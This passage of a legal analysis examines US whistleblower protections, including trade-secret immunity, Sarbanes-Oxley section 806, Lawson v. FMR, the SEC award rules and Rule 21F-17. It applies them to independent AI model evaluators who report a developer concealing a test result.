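| False Claims Act, 31 U.S.C. 3730(h) | An "employee, contractor, or agent" | Fraud against the federal government | No express override, so courts decide |

#### Trade-secret immunity

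The trade-secret immunity is the most widely available of the three because it does not depend on who employs or pays the person. The report can go to a federal, state or local official, according to JD Supra. In this respect the immunity is broader than the AI bill, since a researcher could use it to tell California's attorney general about a suspected violation of SB 53. It does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

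A lawsuit in Ohio shows how the immunity works for someone much like the researcher in the test case. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that helped the electricity company FirstEnergy with an internal audit, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Files Retaliation Lawsuit Against FirstEnergy Corp* (2020). He suspected that FirstEnergy had broken securities law in connection with a $1.3 billion bailout of two nuclear plants. In July 2020 he gave company documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission through his lawyers. Clearsulting fired him that summer for downloading client information without permission, and both companies sued him in September.

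In *FirstEnergy Corp. v. Pircio* (2021), Judge Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio dismissed the trade-secret claims because Pircio had disclosed the secrets only to his lawyers, to report suspected violations of federal law. Calabrese also dismissed a computer-crime claim because the companies had not alleged that Pircio hacked anything. Exchange Monitor reports that in a later order, Calabrese expressed "a grave concern" that the companies had sued to obstruct justice or interfere with the investigations.

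Clearsulting could pursue its contract claim, but only for conduct that the federal whistleblower laws did not protect. According to Correia & Puth, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, the judge limited the claim this way because Pircio's employment contract incorporated those laws. If an evaluator's contract lacked such wording, the immunity would still defeat a trade-secret claim, but the developer could sue for breach of the access agreement, and the evaluator would have to persuade the court that enforcing the agreement would be against public policy.

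That argument is much stronger for a report to the government than for a disclosure to the press. Joshua Callington, a compliance auditor for the testing company UL, was a named source for a 2023 *New York Times* article about auditors who failed to detect migrant child labour. UL found that he had transferred more than 76,000 confidential documents to himself and had given some of its documents to the newspaper. It fired him and sued. In August 2025 a federal judge in Illinois agreed that he had spoken on a matter of public interest, but held that whistleblower laws did not excuse him from his confidentiality agreements. Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) notes that the judge distinguished his disclosures from reports to government authorities, which may receive some protection.

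An AI evaluator who finds a hidden danger would therefore take a serious risk by going to a journalist. AIWI and CARMA propose protecting public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. No American law allows employees to go directly to the public in this way, according to Gitau and colleagues, so this may be among the harder proposals to pass.

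#### Staff of federal contractors

The contractor law protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees who report to members of Congress and certain other recipients. A separate statute covers defence and NASA contractors. Employees have three years to complain to an inspector general and can later sue in federal court, according to National Law Review (2026). Federal contracting rules also bar contractors from requiring confidentiality agreements that stop employees from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators.

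The researcher in the test case could use this law against the evaluation organisation if the organisation had a federal grant or worked as a subcontractor on a developer's federal contract. The researcher could then report a substantial and specific danger even if it broke no law. The law would not cover an organisation that runs entirely on donations, so two researchers who tested the same model for different non-profits could have very different rights.

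Congress may extend the contractor law to organisations. On 20 July 2026 the House passed H.R. 5578, which would protect contractors, subcontractors and grantees themselves as well as their employees (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill reached the Senate calendar the next day. Under the bill, an evaluation organisation that tested a model as a federal subcontractor could have its own claim if it reported a danger and lost the work. Like the AI bill, H.R. 5578 will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress convenes.

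On 20 November President Trump issued an executive order requiring federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. The order may confuse some contractors' staff, but it cannot override the contractor law, and employees generally do not need their employer's permission to make a protected report. But National Law Review warns that individual managers may not know how to respond when an employee has been in contact with Congress.

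#### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against the government and share in any money recovered. It also protects an "employee, contractor, or agent" against retaliation, so a paid individual tester could be covered as a contractor. An unpaid tester might claim to be the developer's agent, but an independent evaluator would not normally act on the developer's behalf.

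The act would help in the test case only if the developer had sought federal money. If it sold the model to a government agency and concealed the bad result to win or keep the contract, an evaluator who tried to stop this could be protected. If the developer misled only the public, there would be no false claim to report.

Unlike the contractor law, the False Claims Act has no clause banning waivers, so an evaluator who took confidential records to the government would have to rely on a court's reluctance to enforce a contract that would conceal fraud. Giving a lawyer only the documents that relate to the suspected fraud would be safer. Pircio's contract claim survived for any conduct outside the federal protections, and an evaluator who copied a developer's files indiscriminately could face a similar claim.

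## Contractors' employees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (18 U.S.C. 1514A) protects employees of a publicly traded company's contractors who report suspected fraud. Michael Pircio was such an employee, and his consulting firm fired him after he took FirstEnergy's documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress passed the act after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, took part in its fraud. The section's protection for AI evaluators is greatly limited because it covers fraud, not dangerous technology, and because courts have mostly applied it only against the whistleblower's own employer, even when the client retaliated.

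### Carl Bass and Enron

Carl Bass was a partner in Andersen's Houston office and a member of its Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's auditors on difficult questions. In December 1999 he objected to Enron using one derivative (a contract whose value depends on some other price) to hedge another, according to CNN/Money (2002). The next year he questioned how Enron accounted for a deal with Blockbuster, a video rental chain, on which Enron wanted to show a $50 million gain. Enron also wanted to combine the results of four related entities to avoid reporting a $300 million loss in early 2001. Bass and a colleague advised against combining them, but the audit team ignored the advice, according to another partner's testimony reported by Fox News.

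Enron officials complained about Carl Bass to David Duncan, the Andersen partner in charge of the account, and Duncan's lawyer confirmed this in the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. An Andersen executive wrote in a note quoted by Fox News, "Client sees need to replace Carl." Andersen took Bass off the Enron work, and CBS News reports that he also lost his place in the standards group. He was still a partner when he testified at the firm's trial in 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Partner Denies Orders to Shred*.

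Bass had advised colleagues, as his firm employed him to do, and had not gone to the authorities. Enron could not discipline him itself, so it complained to his firm, which had the power to do so.

In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the leading U.S. Supreme Court case on section 806, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg described two firms that punished employees who had displeased Enron. In 1998, Merrill Lynch replaced an analyst whose "neutral" rating had angered Enron's executives, because it wanted more of the company's business. UBS PaineWebber fired a broker for advising some Enron employees to sell their shares, within hours of a complaint from Enron. The Senate report on the whistleblower provision gave four examples of retaliation, two of them by an outside professional's own employer. Enron's lawyers had advised the company that the law at the time generally allowed it to silence whistleblowers.

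### What section 806 protects

Section 806 forbids a public company, or any "officer, employee, contractor, subcontractor, or agent" of one, from retaliating against "an employee". The employee must have reported what they reasonably believed to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of a federal law on shareholder fraud. The report must have gone to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, the employee's supervisor, or someone else at the employer with authority to investigate misconduct.

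The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, handles complaints. OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under Section 806* (2015) explains that an employee has 180 days to file one. The rest of the procedure resembles the federal AI bill's, including the two-step burden of proof and the ban on waivers. An employee who goes on to federal court can request a jury trial.

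The usual standard of reasonable belief should help a machine-learning researcher, whom a court would not expect to know securities law as well as an accountant does. But the researcher must also have actually believed that the conduct broke one of the laws the Act lists, so one who thought only about the model's dangers, not about fraud, would not be protected.

### Lawson v. FMR

Section 806 bars a public company's contractors from retaliating against "an employee", but its wording left it unclear whether this meant the contractors' own employees or only the public company's.

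Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. Lawson, a senior finance director, said that her company's accounting methods overstated the cost of running the funds. Zang, a portfolio manager, raised concerns about inaccuracies in a draft document for the SEC. Lawson alleged that her employer drove her out, and Zang alleged that his employer fired him. The funds were public companies, but like nearly all mutual funds they had no employees of their own. The management companies, known collectively as FMR, argued that section 806 protected only employees of public companies. That reading would have excluded everyone who worked on the funds.

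In March 2014 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Lawson and Zang by six votes to three. It held that the law covered them and sent the case back without deciding whether FMR had retaliated.

Ginsburg argued from the text that "no contractor may discharge an employee" ordinarily refers to the contractor's own employee. A contractor rarely has the power to fire or demote its client's staff, and it cannot reinstate them, which is one of the remedies. FMR replied that Congress had listed contractors to stop public companies from hiring an outside firm to carry out retaliatory dismissals. Ginsburg answered that a company that orders a dismissal is liable for it even if an outside firm carries it out.

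Her argument from purpose relied on Enron. Sarbanes-Oxley gave outside accountants and lawyers new reporting duties, and no other part of the Act protected them if their firms punished them for complying. She reasoned that it would have been odd for Congress to investigate what happened to people like Bass and then leave their employers free to retaliate again.

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed about the text but rejected the use of legislative history. He pointed out that Senator Paul Sarbanes, the act's lead sponsor in the Senate, had told colleagues that it applied "exclusively to public companies".

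### The objection that contractor coverage has no natural limit

Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority had given the law a "stunning reach", extending it to disputes that have nothing to do with investors. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a babysitter could sue a parent who worked at Walmart, a public company, after losing the job for reporting that the parent's teenage son might be involved in internet fraud. A small firm that cleaned a Starbucks could face a federal case for retaliating against an employee who had reported a false invoice from another customer.

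Ginsburg conceded that, on her reading, the text covers the household staff of a public company's employees. She considered the problem "more theoretical than real". The Department of Labor had treated contractors' employees as protected for almost a decade, and nobody could name a case in which one had brought a claim unrelated to shareholder fraud. Sotomayor replied that the lack of such cases proved little, because the law had been unsettled for most of that time.

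Sotomayor also argued that Congress had left outside professionals to specialist regulators. The board that oversees public-company auditors can fine a firm $15 million or end its registration, which might deter retaliation better than an employee's lawsuit would. Ginsburg called this "cold comfort" to an accountant who had already lost a job. Bass's later career supports her point. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Texas Board Seeks Disciplinary Action Against Seven Accountants Involved in Enron Case* (2005) named him as one of the seven. Texas later revoked his licence, which surprised some experts, and one told the Associated Press that Bass deserved a medal. The Texas board was concerned with the quality of the audits and may have had good grounds, but an employee who objects to a client's conduct cannot count on a professional regulator for protection.

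The majority mentioned two possible limits without adopting either. Lawson and Zang suggested that "contractor" means a firm whose work for the public company lasts a significant time. The government suggested that the report must relate to the contractor's work for the public company. Scalia liked the government's limit as policy but found no basis for it in the text.

Lower courts have adopted something like it anyway. Leo Gibney said that a private consulting firm had fired him for reporting that it was defrauding its client, a public company. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania dismissed his claim in *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research, LLC* (2014) because he had not accused the public company itself of fraud, according to National Law Review. A New York court went further in *Anthony v. Northwestern Mutual* (2015). National Law Review reports that it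 limited the section to contractors' employees who are "functionally acting as an employee of a public company" and witness that company's fraud in that role.

In another New York case, private companies had put a payment system on iPads carrying the Delta Air Lines logo. The judge held that a contract with a public company was not enough to bring the companies under section 806, according to the law firm Proskauer. Proskauer also reports that the Labor Department's review board dismissed a claim because the employer's relationships with two public companies did not make it their "contractor".

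Sotomayor was therefore right that people would bring claims with little connection to shareholders, and courts could dismiss them, as Ginsburg had said. But the dismissals have also hurt some people with more serious complaints, such as Gibney, who reported fraud and was well placed to see it.

*Gibney* would not bar a claim by an AI evaluator who reports that a public developer misled investors, because the report concerns the public company's own conduct. But the evaluator's organisation must also be the developer's contractor. A firm that a developer pays to test a model before release probably qualifies. A non-profit that tests the same model for its own research, under an unpaid access agreement, may not be working for the developer. The test in *Anthony* suits evaluators even less, because an evaluator who functions like the developer's employee is not very independent. And if a contractor's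 work must last a significant time, a six-week assessment like Transluce's could be too short.

Sotomayor suggested that Congress could limit the protection of contractors' employees to those in professions that can help detect fraud on shareholders. California's SB 1047 had a similar limit for AI. The objection that coverage would be limitless is much weaker against such a law.

### Retaliation by the client

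*Lawson* clearly lets a contractor's employee sue the contractor, but it is unclear whether it also lets the employee sue the client, even though the client usually wanted the employee removed in the Enron cases.

An auditor's employee could argue from the text of section 806 that the client can be sued. The section forbids a public company to discriminate against "an employee", and Ginsburg insisted that nothing in it confines those words to the employees of a particular employer. Read literally, they could stop a public company from retaliating against its auditor's staff. But much of her opinion weighs against that reading, because she reasoned from the remedies and the list of forbidden acts that Congress had assumed the retaliator would be the whistleblower's employer. She expressly left open whether a contractor could be liable for retaliating against someone else's employee. The case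 did not raise the question of the client's liability, since Lawson and Zang had not sued the funds.

Robert Moody Jr. later tried to sue a client, the publicly traded American National Insurance Company. He owned an insurance agency that sold the company's policies, and he sat on its advisory board. He complained to its directors and officers about suspected breaches of SEC rules and brought a related shareholder suit. According to his complaint, the company then removed him from the advisory board, cancelled his agency's contracts and announced that it would end the agency's office lease.

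In *Moody v. American Nat. Ins. Co* (2020), Judge Jeffrey Brown of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas dismissed the case because Moody was not the company's employee. The Fifth Circuit agreed in *Moody v. American National Insurance Company* (2021). It distinguished *Lawson* because Moody's employer was his own agency, which had not retaliated against him. The Fifth Circuit's decision is unpublished and generally does not bind later courts, but its reasoning would defeat most evaluators' claims against developers.

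Moody's best argument came from the Labor Department's regulations. OSHA's *Definitions* treats anyone "whose employment could be affected by a covered person" as an employee, and covered persons include public companies. This definition fits the researcher in the test case well, since a researcher can easily lose their job if a developer ends their access. OSHA kept the definition after *Lawson* and considered the two consistent. Brown replied that the Supreme Court had not endorsed anything so broad.

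Some decisions have favoured the broader view. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* describes a 2007 case, *Deremer v. Gulfmark Offshore*, about an independent contractor who managed a compliance project for a public company. The department's judge found that he was not an employee in the ordinary sense, but that the regulation protected him against the client because "employment" could include any paid assignment. In 2017 a federal magistrate judge in Minnesota also treated an independent contractor as an employee of the client, Best Buy. Brown was unpersuaded because the opinion barely explained this conclusion, and the claim failed for other reasons.

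An outsider might therefore do better before the Labor Department than in court. But a developer that lost before the department could appeal to a federal court, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

A client can be liable if it used to employ the whistleblower. The digest describes *Kshetrapal v. Dish Network*, in which a former Dish executive had reported fraudulent invoices and later gave evidence about them. He alleged that Dish then told his new employer, a marketing firm, that it would not work with the firm while he was there. In 2015 a New York judge refused to dismiss his claim, and Dish conceded that section 806 covers blacklisting. An evaluator who once worked for a public developer could make the same argument if the developer refused to give their new organisation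 access, though a colleague on the same project who had never worked for the developer probably could not.

Section 1107 of Sarbanes-Oxley makes it a crime for anyone to retaliate by harming a person, including by interfering with their livelihood, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. It is not limited to fraud or public companies, and it does not require an employment relationship. In principle, it could apply to a developer that ended a researcher's access to punish a report to the FBI. But the researcher would depend on a prosecutor to bring the case, and the developer could offer many innocent reasons for ending a voluntary arrangement.

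Congress can protect contractors directly, as it did in its 2020 law on antitrust whistleblowers. That law covers any "employee, contractor, subcontractor, or agent of an employer", according to the regulations reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Definitions*. Under that wording, Moody would not have had to show that he was an employee. *Lawson* offers little support for making a developer liable to an evaluation organisation's staff, although supporters of a wider federal AI bill cite it as a precedent.

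### Which AI developers the section covers

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers companies that have registered securities under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act or must file reports under section 15(d). It also covers subsidiaries whose finances appear in such a company's consolidated accounts. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded, so the section covers their AI divisions, including Google DeepMind. Developers that began as private companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, come under it directly only once they register securities or have to file these reports. Evaluators can check a developer's status in the SEC's public database before reporting anything.

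This can lead to odd differences in protection between people who do the same work. METR's 2026 pilot examined Google and Meta alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. A METR researcher who suspected one of these companies of fraud might or might not be protected, depending on how that company had raised its money.

A private developer may still be a contractor of a public company, for instance if it runs an AI service for that company. *Lawson* could then protect the developer's staff if they reported fraud on the public company's shareholders. An evaluation organisation might even be a subcontractor, but after the Delta case, a chain of contracts alone would not be a close enough connection.

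The limit on subject matter is more serious, because a developer can release a dangerous model without deceiving anyone, and section 806 does not protect a person who reports only the danger. Leaving a test result out of a safety report could be securities fraud if the developer had told investors that the model was safe and the result was important enough to affect their decisions. It could be wire fraud if the developer used the report to get money from a customer. Omitting a minor result, or one that the developer honestly considered unreliable, would support neither theory.

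### The test case

Suppose the developer in the test case is publicly traded. The researcher's report to "a public authority" counts only if that authority is on the section's list, which includes the SEC and the FBI but not California's attorney general. A report to the researcher's manager also counts, so a researcher who told the manager first and a state official afterwards could rely on the earlier report if it was a reason for the dismissal.

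| Claim | Likely position under section 806 |
|---|---|
| Researcher against the evaluation organisation | Possible, if the organisation is a contractor and the researcher reasonably suspected fraud |
| Researcher against the developer | Unlikely, unless the researcher used to work there |
| Evaluation organisation against the developer | No |
| Paid individual contractor against the developer | Unlikely in court, arguable at the Labor Department |
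| Unpaid adviser against the developer | Unlikely |
| Director against the developer | No, unless the director is also an employee |

If the organisation argued that the loss of access left the researcher with no work, the timing and the correspondence would matter a great deal. If it closed the whole project and let everyone go, it might well meet the standard of clear and convincing evidence. If it dismissed only the researcher, hoping the developer would restore access, it would be doing much the same as Andersen did to Bass, and a note like the one about replacing "Carl" would be very damaging.

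As in California, a researcher who won would recover only from the organisation, and the developer would not have to restore access.

Brown's decision in *Moody* directly covers two of the variants. He held that a director is not an employee simply because of that position, and he treated Moody's unelected seat on the advisory board the same way. A director who also had a separate job at the developer, such as chief scientist, could sue as an employee. Bass's own position would also have been uncertain, because a partner who helps run a firm may count as an owner rather than an employee.

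## The SEC award rules for directors, auditors and consultants

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people whose reports help it enforce securities law. It limits when directors, compliance staff and some outside professionals can receive awards, because they often learn of violations through work meant to uncover or correct them. These limits do not affect their protection against retaliation. Most researchers who test AI models could collect an award, but an auditor a developer hires to check its legal compliance usually could not.

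### How the award programme works

Congress created the SEC's award programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. To qualify for an award, a whistleblower must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to an enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million. The award is 10% to 30% of the money collected, according to the SEC (2014). If a developer paid $20 million for misleading investors about the safety of its models, the award would be $2 million to $6 million.

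The SEC programme covers private companies as well as publicly traded ones, since a private company can also defraud its investors, whereas section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley mainly covers publicly traded companies. But the programme covers only securities law, so a report that a model is dangerous is not enough on its own, as is also the case under section 806.

Original information must come from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis. Under the SEC's rule, *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions* (eCFR), this includes facts learned from conversations and observations at work, and analysis of public information that reveals something not generally known. An expert who showed that a developer's published test results could not be right might therefore qualify without access to the model.

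A report is voluntary only if the whistleblower makes it before the SEC or certain other authorities, including state attorneys general, ask about the subject. If California's attorney general questioned an evaluator about the Hugging Face incident, the evaluator could probably no longer earn an award by taking the same matter to the SEC. Telling a journalist first is also risky. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who received nothing after he tipped off a reporter about possible foreign bribery but went to the SEC only when its investigation was well under way.

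The SEC last amended this rule in 2022, and the exclusions were still in force in June 2026. Award payments fell from $225 million in the 2024 fiscal year to just over $60 million in 2025, and the SEC made no awards between 30 September 2025 and 26 February 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2026* (2026). The pace has since picked up, and Smoak (2026), in *SEC Continues Flood of Whistleblower Awards*, counts 14 award orders in the last nine days of September 2026, the largest round so far.

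### Who is excluded

Rule 21F-4(b)(4)(iii) lists four groups of people whose information does not count as their own knowledge.

**Officers, directors, trustees and partners** cannot base an award claim on allegations that someone else brought to them, or on information from the company's processes for dealing with possible violations. When it adopted the rules in 2011, the SEC gave the example of a complaint to the company's hotline. A director could not normally earn an award by passing on the quarterly disclosures that boards receive under SB 53. But an officer who personally discovers that senior colleagues are breaking securities law is eligible.

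**Compliance and internal audit staff** are excluded if this work is their principal duty, as is anyone at an outside firm that a company has retained for such work. Illinois's annual audits look like compliance work. A non-profit that tests a model for its own research is not doing compliance work, and if it is unpaid, the developer may not have "retained" it. One claimant disputed the exclusion, telling the SEC that they had neither been compliance staff nor worked for an outside compliance firm, and cited two of the exceptions in case the SEC disagreed.

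The rules also exclude **staff of firms retained to investigate possible violations of law**. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident was probably not such an investigation, because its seven questions were about how the models had behaved, not whether OpenAI had broken the law.

**Staff of public accounting firms** cannot claim an award using what they learn about a client's violations during certain engagements that securities law requires, such as the annual audit of a stockbroking firm.

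Congress itself wrote a separate bar on awards for the most important engagement, the audit of a public company's financial statements. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who discovers an illegal act must tell the company's management and audit committee, and the audit firm must tell the SEC if the company does not. An auditor who does not follow this procedure cannot receive an award. The bar also covers colleagues whom the audit team consults, so it would have applied to Carl Bass, whom Andersen's auditors consulted about Enron, had it existed then. However, an auditor who reports that their own firm broke section 10A or professional standards can receive a share of any penalties the firm or the client pays.

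Two further exclusions could affect an AI evaluator. Communications covered by attorney-client privilege generally do not qualify, so if a developer engaged an evaluator through its lawyers, the findings might be excluded. Information obtained from an excluded person also does not qualify, unless the report is about that person. An evaluator could therefore use information from an ordinary researcher at the developer, but generally not from its compliance officer. SEC staff relied on this second exclusion when they recommended denying a claim described in a 2026 order (SEC (2026)).

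### The exceptions and the awards made under them

A member of the four groups can still receive an award in three situations.

The first exception applies when the person reasonably believes a report is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. The SEC expects most claimants to show that responsible managers knew of the problem and were not acting on it. A compliance officer who showed this received between $1.4 million and $1.6 million (SEC, 2015). Danger to the public is not enough on its own, so a model that could help someone build a weapon would meet this test only through the losses it might cause the company or its investors.

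A person can also report if they reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation, for instance by destroying documents. The SEC (2020) paid more than $300,000 on this basis to someone who had learned of violations through audit work.

Otherwise, the person can report once 120 days have passed since they told the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or their own supervisor. If those people already knew, the 120 days run from when the whistleblower learned of the problem. This exception has produced several awards:

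- more than $300,000 in August 2014, to an audit and compliance employee whose company had ignored an internal report;
- $475,000 to $575,000 in March 2015, to a former officer, according to the SEC's *Former Company Officer Earns Half-Million Dollar Whistleblower Award for Reporting Fraud Case* (2015);
- $450,000 in March 2020, to someone with compliance duties (SEC (2020));
- $9 million in July 2023, to someone in a compliance position, according to Zuckerman Law's *Compliance Personnel, Auditors, Officers, and Directors Can Obtain SEC Whistleblower Awards*.

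The law firm Alston & Bird (2021) also reports a combined award of more than $1 million to three people with compliance roles. None of these announcements describes a recipient as an outside consultant, although the SEC withholds details that could identify anyone.

The statutory bar on awards to financial auditors has exceptions for injury and obstruction, but none that lets auditors qualify after waiting 120 days. The SEC thought a 120-day exception unnecessary because an audit firm that fails to report promptly has itself broken the law, and its staff can report that violation immediately.

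### The SEC's reasons and the objections to them

The SEC was mainly worried about "front running". A compliance officer who could earn millions by taking a hotline complaint to the government would have a reason to do so before the company could investigate. The SEC also did not want auditors to receive a windfall for doing their jobs.

Whistleblower advocates, including the National Whistleblowers Center and Taxpayers Against Fraud, replied that Congress had already listed the people who could not receive awards and had not authorised the SEC to add more. They also argued that the exclusions would disqualify the people most likely to know about misconduct. In response, the SEC narrowed the exclusions somewhat. Its draft had covered supervisors at every level, but the final rule covers only officers and people of similar rank. The draft had also let excluded people report if the company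 failed to inform the SEC within "a reasonable time". Critics on both sides found this too vague, so the SEC replaced it with a fixed period.

The advocates' legal argument may be somewhat stronger now that courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. In February 2026 a federal appeals court sent part of an SEC case back because the lower court had treated the agency's interpretation as authoritative (Morrison Foerster report). But Congress expressly gave the SEC power to write rules for the award programme, which would make the exclusions harder to overturn.

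PwC, Deloitte and KPMG asked the SEC to broaden its exclusions to cover information from any service to an audit client, not just the required audit. PwC, KPMG and Ernst & Young also opposed awards for reporting their own firms' conduct. The SEC refused, because investors rely on auditors to act as gatekeepers and wrongdoing by an audit firm should come to light quickly. The District of Columbia Bar warned that a junior auditor may be unable to change anything if senior colleagues will not oppose the client, a problem similar to the one Bass faced.

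Companies asked the SEC to exclude consultants on subjects such as strategy, risk and ethics, partly because clients might be less candid with them. The SEC decided excluding them would shut out too many people with inside knowledge of violations, so a consultant who advises a developer on AI safety can receive an award unless the work amounts to compliance, internal audit or a legal investigation.

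### Awards for people paid to find problems

The front-running concern applies to AI evaluators too, even though the exclusions mostly do not. A tester who found evidence of fraud could leave it out of the report to the developer and send it to the SEC instead, delaying any correction. The rules give whistleblowers some reason to report internally first. If they then go to the SEC within 120 days, they are treated as having done so on the date of the internal report, and they can also get credit for what the company's own investigation finds and passes on. But outside evaluators may have no internal process to use, since SB 53 only requires developers to provide one for covered employees.

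The temptation to hold back findings for the sake of an award is probably weak. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, although two people sent a large share of them, and by December 2020 it had paid only 124 people since the programme began. An evaluator who held back findings would be risking future access to models for a small chance of payment. But for someone who has already lost that access, an award may be the only compensation available.

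An evaluation organisation could not remove the temptation by making its staff waive their right to SEC awards. In 2016 the SEC fined BlueLinx, a building products distributor, $265,000 over severance agreements that required departing employees to waive that right.

A compulsory auditor in Illinois would be excluded while a voluntary tester would not, which makes some sense because state officials can already read the auditor's report.

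### Protection without an award

People who cannot receive an award can still be protected. Dodd-Frank forbids employers to retaliate against whistleblowers, and the SEC's 2011 rules apply this ban "irrespective of whether the whistleblower is ultimately entitled to an award". The SEC reasoned that people would be afraid to come forward if their protection depended on the success of a later case.

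In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), however, the Supreme Court limited Dodd-Frank's protection to people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, alleged that it fired him after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not told the SEC. The agency's 2011 rules extended protection to some internal reports, but the Court unanimously held that the rules conflicted with the Act's definition of a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC. The SEC's *Whistleblower Program Rules* (2020) revised the retaliation rule to follow the decision.

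Someone who reports only internally must now rely on section 806, which has a 180-day time limit. Dodd-Frank offers double back pay, immediate access to federal court and usually six years to sue. The difference matters most to excluded people, because to qualify for an award under the 120-day exception they must report internally and then wait without Dodd-Frank's protection.

Dodd-Frank could help a researcher whom section 806 does not cover. The Act forbids retaliation by an "employer", which does not have to be a public company or its contractor. If a researcher at a non-profit told the SEC that a private developer had defrauded investors, and the non-profit then dismissed them, they could have a claim against the non-profit. A claim against the developer would be much harder, because the Act concerns the terms and conditions of employment.

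### An example of the 120-day wait

Suppose a publicly traded AI developer hires a consulting firm to check its compliance with the law. On 11 January 2027, one of the firm's consultants uses the developer's reporting process to tell its chief legal officer that a statement to investors conceals a serious test failure. Neither the developer nor the firm acts on the report, and the consultant has not contacted the SEC.

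| Date in 2027 | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The consultant reports internally | The 120 days begin |
| 12 February | The firm dismisses the consultant | No Dodd-Frank claim, but possibly one under section 806 |
| 11 May | 120 days have passed | The consultant can report to the SEC and be eligible for an award |
| 11 August | 180 days have passed since the dismissal | Last day for a section 806 complaint |

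If the consultant learned in March that the developer was deleting test logs to block an investigation, they could go to the SEC immediately under the obstruction exception.

The exception requires at least 120 days to have passed, but the rule that backdates a report requires the consultant to file within 120 days. If both rules are read literally, only a report filed on 11 May satisfies them. The consultant could still file later, but the report would not be backdated, so if a colleague had told the SEC in April, the consultant might have nothing new to offer. The SEC (2021) warns that missing a required step or deadline can disqualify a claimant.

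If the consultant had reported to the SEC on 11 January, Dodd-Frank would have covered the dismissal. But the information would not have counted towards an award unless another exception applied, and it is unclear whether repeating the report in May would fix this. A consultant who cares more about protection than money is better off reporting immediately. Waiting also leaves investors uninformed for four months, and the SEC stressed in 2011 that companies should not treat the waiting period as a grace period.

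### Rule 21F-17 and access agreements

Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding another person's communication with the SEC about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding. The SEC explained that a threat can silence people even when no court would enforce the agreement. The rule makes an exception for agreements that protect information obtained through a client's legal representation.

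The rule is unusually useful to outsiders because it does not depend on employment. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over agreements it had asked hundreds of clients to sign when settling disputes with them. According to the SEC, the agreements let clients answer the agency's inquiries but not contact it voluntarily. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

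OpenAI's published contract excerpts have a similar gap, since they do not mention voluntary reports. If the full agreements contain no exception for such reports, the SEC could object on the same grounds. A developer that threatened to end an evaluator's access for contacting the SEC might also break the rule, which covers "any action" to impede a report. But the rule protects only communications with the SEC, so it would not help an evaluator who went to California's attorney general. Any penalties also go to the government rather than to the person silenced.

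### The test case

The researcher in the test case can benefit from these rules only if they told the SEC and the omitted result suggests a securities violation.

| Who reports to the SEC | Award | Dodd-Frank protection |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher at an organisation that tests models for its own research | Possible | Likely against the organisation, unlikely against the developer |
| Researcher at a firm hired to audit legal compliance | Only under an exception | The same |
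| Evaluation organisation | No, because only individuals qualify | No |
| Paid individual contractor | Possible, unless hired for compliance or a legal investigation | Doubtful |
| Unpaid adviser | Possible | Unlikely |
| Director | Depends on how they learned of the omission | Unlikely, unless also an employee |

If the director learned of the omission from a compliance team report in the board papers, they would have to satisfy one of the exceptions to be eligible for an award. If they noticed it by comparing ordinary test results with the published safety report, they could be eligible at once. Either way, any award would probably arrive years after the director had lost their board seat.

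## United States v. Arthur Young and the argument about client candour

Companies asked the SEC not to pay awards to consultants partly because clients might be less frank with someone who could earn money by reporting them. This candour argument also applies to protection against retaliation. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a version of it for auditors in 1984, in a dispute over an oil company's audit papers. The Court's reasons only partly fit AI evaluators, because the law requires public companies to have an audit, while most AI developers can refuse an evaluation.

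### The argument at its strongest

Suppose a developer asks a consultant whether a model is safe to release. To give useful advice, the consultant needs to know about the failed tests, the staff who object and the shortcuts the company took to meet a deadline. Managers will describe these frankly only if they expect the consultant to keep them private. If the consultant may report them to the attorney general, the managers can leave out the worst facts, hire someone known for discretion, ask a lawyer instead, or ask nobody. The consultant then has nothing to report, and the developer is less likely to fix the problem.

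Legislators may notice the benefits of whistleblower protection but miss this harm, because a whistleblower's report leaves a record and a conversation that never took place does not.

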